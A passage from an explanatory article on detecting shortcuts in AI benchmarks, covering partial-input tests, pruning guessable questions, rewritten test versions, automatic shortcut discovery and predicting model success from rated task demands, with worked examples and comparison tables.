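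They also tried an automatic method that removes the most guessable questions in batches and retests the rest after each batch. It widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points when applied separately to each question type. A version that ranked all multiple-choice questions together and all numerical questions together removed 19.5% of the benchmark and left the gap at 12.4 points. On MMMU, where the test had found little to learn, removing 100 flagged questions had about the same effect as removing 100 at random.

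The 48.7 is a score on the pruned benchmark, not an external score. The rules removed 86% of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2% of the easy ones, and this change in the mix of questions may explain some of the drop. Brown and colleagues didn't repeat their test on the pruned version, and they warn that pruning can create new patterns in the answers.

Which questions are flagged also depends on the diagnostic model. The language model and the random forest flagged largely different questions, with only 68 of 1,132 on both lists. This may partly be because the language model's ranking subtracted the model's prior knowledge and the forest's did not. But even the rankings from two language models of similar size correlated only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.58. A flagged question is therefore worth a designer's inspection, but the list is not a definitive account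 of the benchmark's faults.

### What a chance score leaves open

A benchmark may still have shortcuts even if a partial-input test finds none. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber warned of this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines* (2019). Brown and colleagues cite that paper for the point that no partial-input test can detect a cue involving the part of the input it leaves out.

For example, suppose a benchmark asks whether a photograph contains a dog. Half of the questions begin "Is there" and half begin "Can you see". With each wording, half of the photographs are bright and half are dark. By accident, the answer is always yes when "Is there" comes with a bright photograph or "Can you see" with a dark one, and no otherwise.

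A model given only the question or only the photograph's brightness will be right half the time, but a model given both can get every answer right without recognising a dog. Training on the test set wouldn't reveal this shortcut either, because the model in that test isn't given the photographs.

Less contrived cues can have the same structure. In reading comprehension, a model may choose the phrase closest to words from the question. A test with only the question or only the passage would not detect this, because the cue depends on matching the two. A chance score also depends on the model tested, so a stronger model, or the same model with more training, might find a cue that the first one missed.

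### Rewriting the questions

Designers can instead change the suspected cue and test the model on a rewritten version of the benchmark, as described in the previous section. GSM-Symbolic, for example, tests language models on school maths problems generated from templates with new names and numbers.

Shortcut tests predate today's models. Ho and colleagues describe tests in which researchers added distracting sentences to a passage, reworded the question or changed one of the wrong options. In other tests, they changed the passage slightly so that the correct answer changed. In one attack, adding a short piece of text made models trained on SQuAD give the same answer to 72% of the "why" questions.

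In the four-option example, the model may have known some of the answers that the options gave away, and a rewritten test can show roughly how many. Suppose the designers remove the cues from all 300 questions and the options-only score falls to chance (0.25), which suggests that the known cues are gone. If the full score falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the model probably knew about half of the 80 answers that the options used to give away.

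Individual answers need careful interpretation because a guess can come out differently the second time. If the model gets 45 questions right only in the original version and 15 right only in the new one, about 15 of the 45 losses are probably due to chance. The difference between the scores is 0.10, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.15, so the model could have needed a cue for anywhere from about 20 to 60 answers.

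If the designers kept the difficulty the same, a drop in score is evidence that the model relies on the cues they changed, which the partial-input score can't provide. The distracting sentences in some older tests look unnatural, according to the survey, so a drop on those tests may not predict how a model would do on ordinary text.

A related method finds candidate cues automatically. In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) hid the words in an input one at a time, starting with the least important, until the model changed its answer. The words still visible just before the change are a possible shortcut. The researchers then checked how the model handled those words in a second dataset.

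They applied this to a language model trained on natural language inference, with a deliberately harder dataset as the second environment. In the original data, when the hypothesis contained "never" and the model answered "contradiction", it was right 99.3% of the time. In the harder dataset, it gave that answer in 80.3% of the cases with "never". Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 9 points lower on those cases than on the whole dataset.

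The harder dataset's general difficulty can't explain the 9 points, because the comparison is within that dataset, although cases with "never" might be harder than average. The method needs labelled data from a second environment, so it can't replace an estimate from internal data.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates how much each question demands of a model and uses the ratings to predict whether a particular model will answer it correctly. It does not try to remove shortcuts. A version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*.

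A language model rates each question on 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences. These ratings run from 0, which means that the question doesn't need the ability, to "5 or above". A 19th rating describes how hard the answer is to guess. For each model under test, a random forest learns how the 19 ratings relate to the model's successes and failures on 16,108 questions.

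Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones. On a new benchmark where three-quarters of the questions are hard, it should score 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.60. This is like reweighting patients by age, but with question ratings instead of patient characteristics. Both methods need some information about the target. Here, someone has to rate the new questions, but the model doesn't have to answer them.

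Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 models and 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. They compared it with a language model trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a random forest that used word embeddings. The table gives the average AUROC, with more accurate models weighted more heavily. AUROC here is the probability that the predictor rates a question the model got right above one it got wrong.

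| What the researchers held out | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The ratings were no better than the trained language model on random questions, but they outperformed the other methods on new tasks and benchmarks, where those methods lost more accuracy. This suggests the ratings capture something more general than the wording of particular benchmarks.

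The method worked less well for some of the stronger models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.853 on random questions to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the range of tasks and a shortage of very hard questions. The shortage would matter even more for today's models, which are much stronger than o1.

Microsoft's article *ADeLe* reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-405B. This figure appears to be the preprint's AUROC for random questions, which was 0.882 and 0.870 for those two models. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was lower, at 0.826 and 0.818. An AUROC of 0.88 also doesn't mean that 88% of individual predictions are correct.

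Averaging the predicted probabilities would give an estimate of a benchmark's overall score, so the accuracy of those probabilities matters most. On new benchmarks, predicted and actual success rates differed by about 0.04 on average. This is encouraging, but the figure pools questions from different benchmarks, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out, as they did in the medical study.

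A shortcut can also inflate the method's prediction. In the example above, suppose half of the model's successes on hard questions came from cues in the wording. If the new benchmark lacked those cues, and the model failed without them, the model would score 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.41, but the method would still predict 0.60. One of the 18 scales measures how unusual a question is, to allow for questions the model may have seen in training, but the ratings could miss other shortcuts, such as the kitchen items or the dishwashers.

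### What each method can flag

The table gives our judgement of what each method can show by itself.

| Method | Weakness in the benchmark | Reliance of a particular model | Score in a new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-input test | Yes, for cues in the part that remains | No | No |
| Transposed shuffling formula | Only what the partial-input test shows | No | Only if the model knows none of the answers it could guess |
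| Training on the test set | Yes, including patterns nobody had noticed | No | No |
| Rewriting the questions | Yes, if models lose accuracy when a cue changes | Yes, for the cues that changed | Measured for the rewritten version, unknown elsewhere |
| Demand-based prediction | Yes, if the questions don't require the claimed ability | No | Yes, if success depends on the ratings in the same way there |
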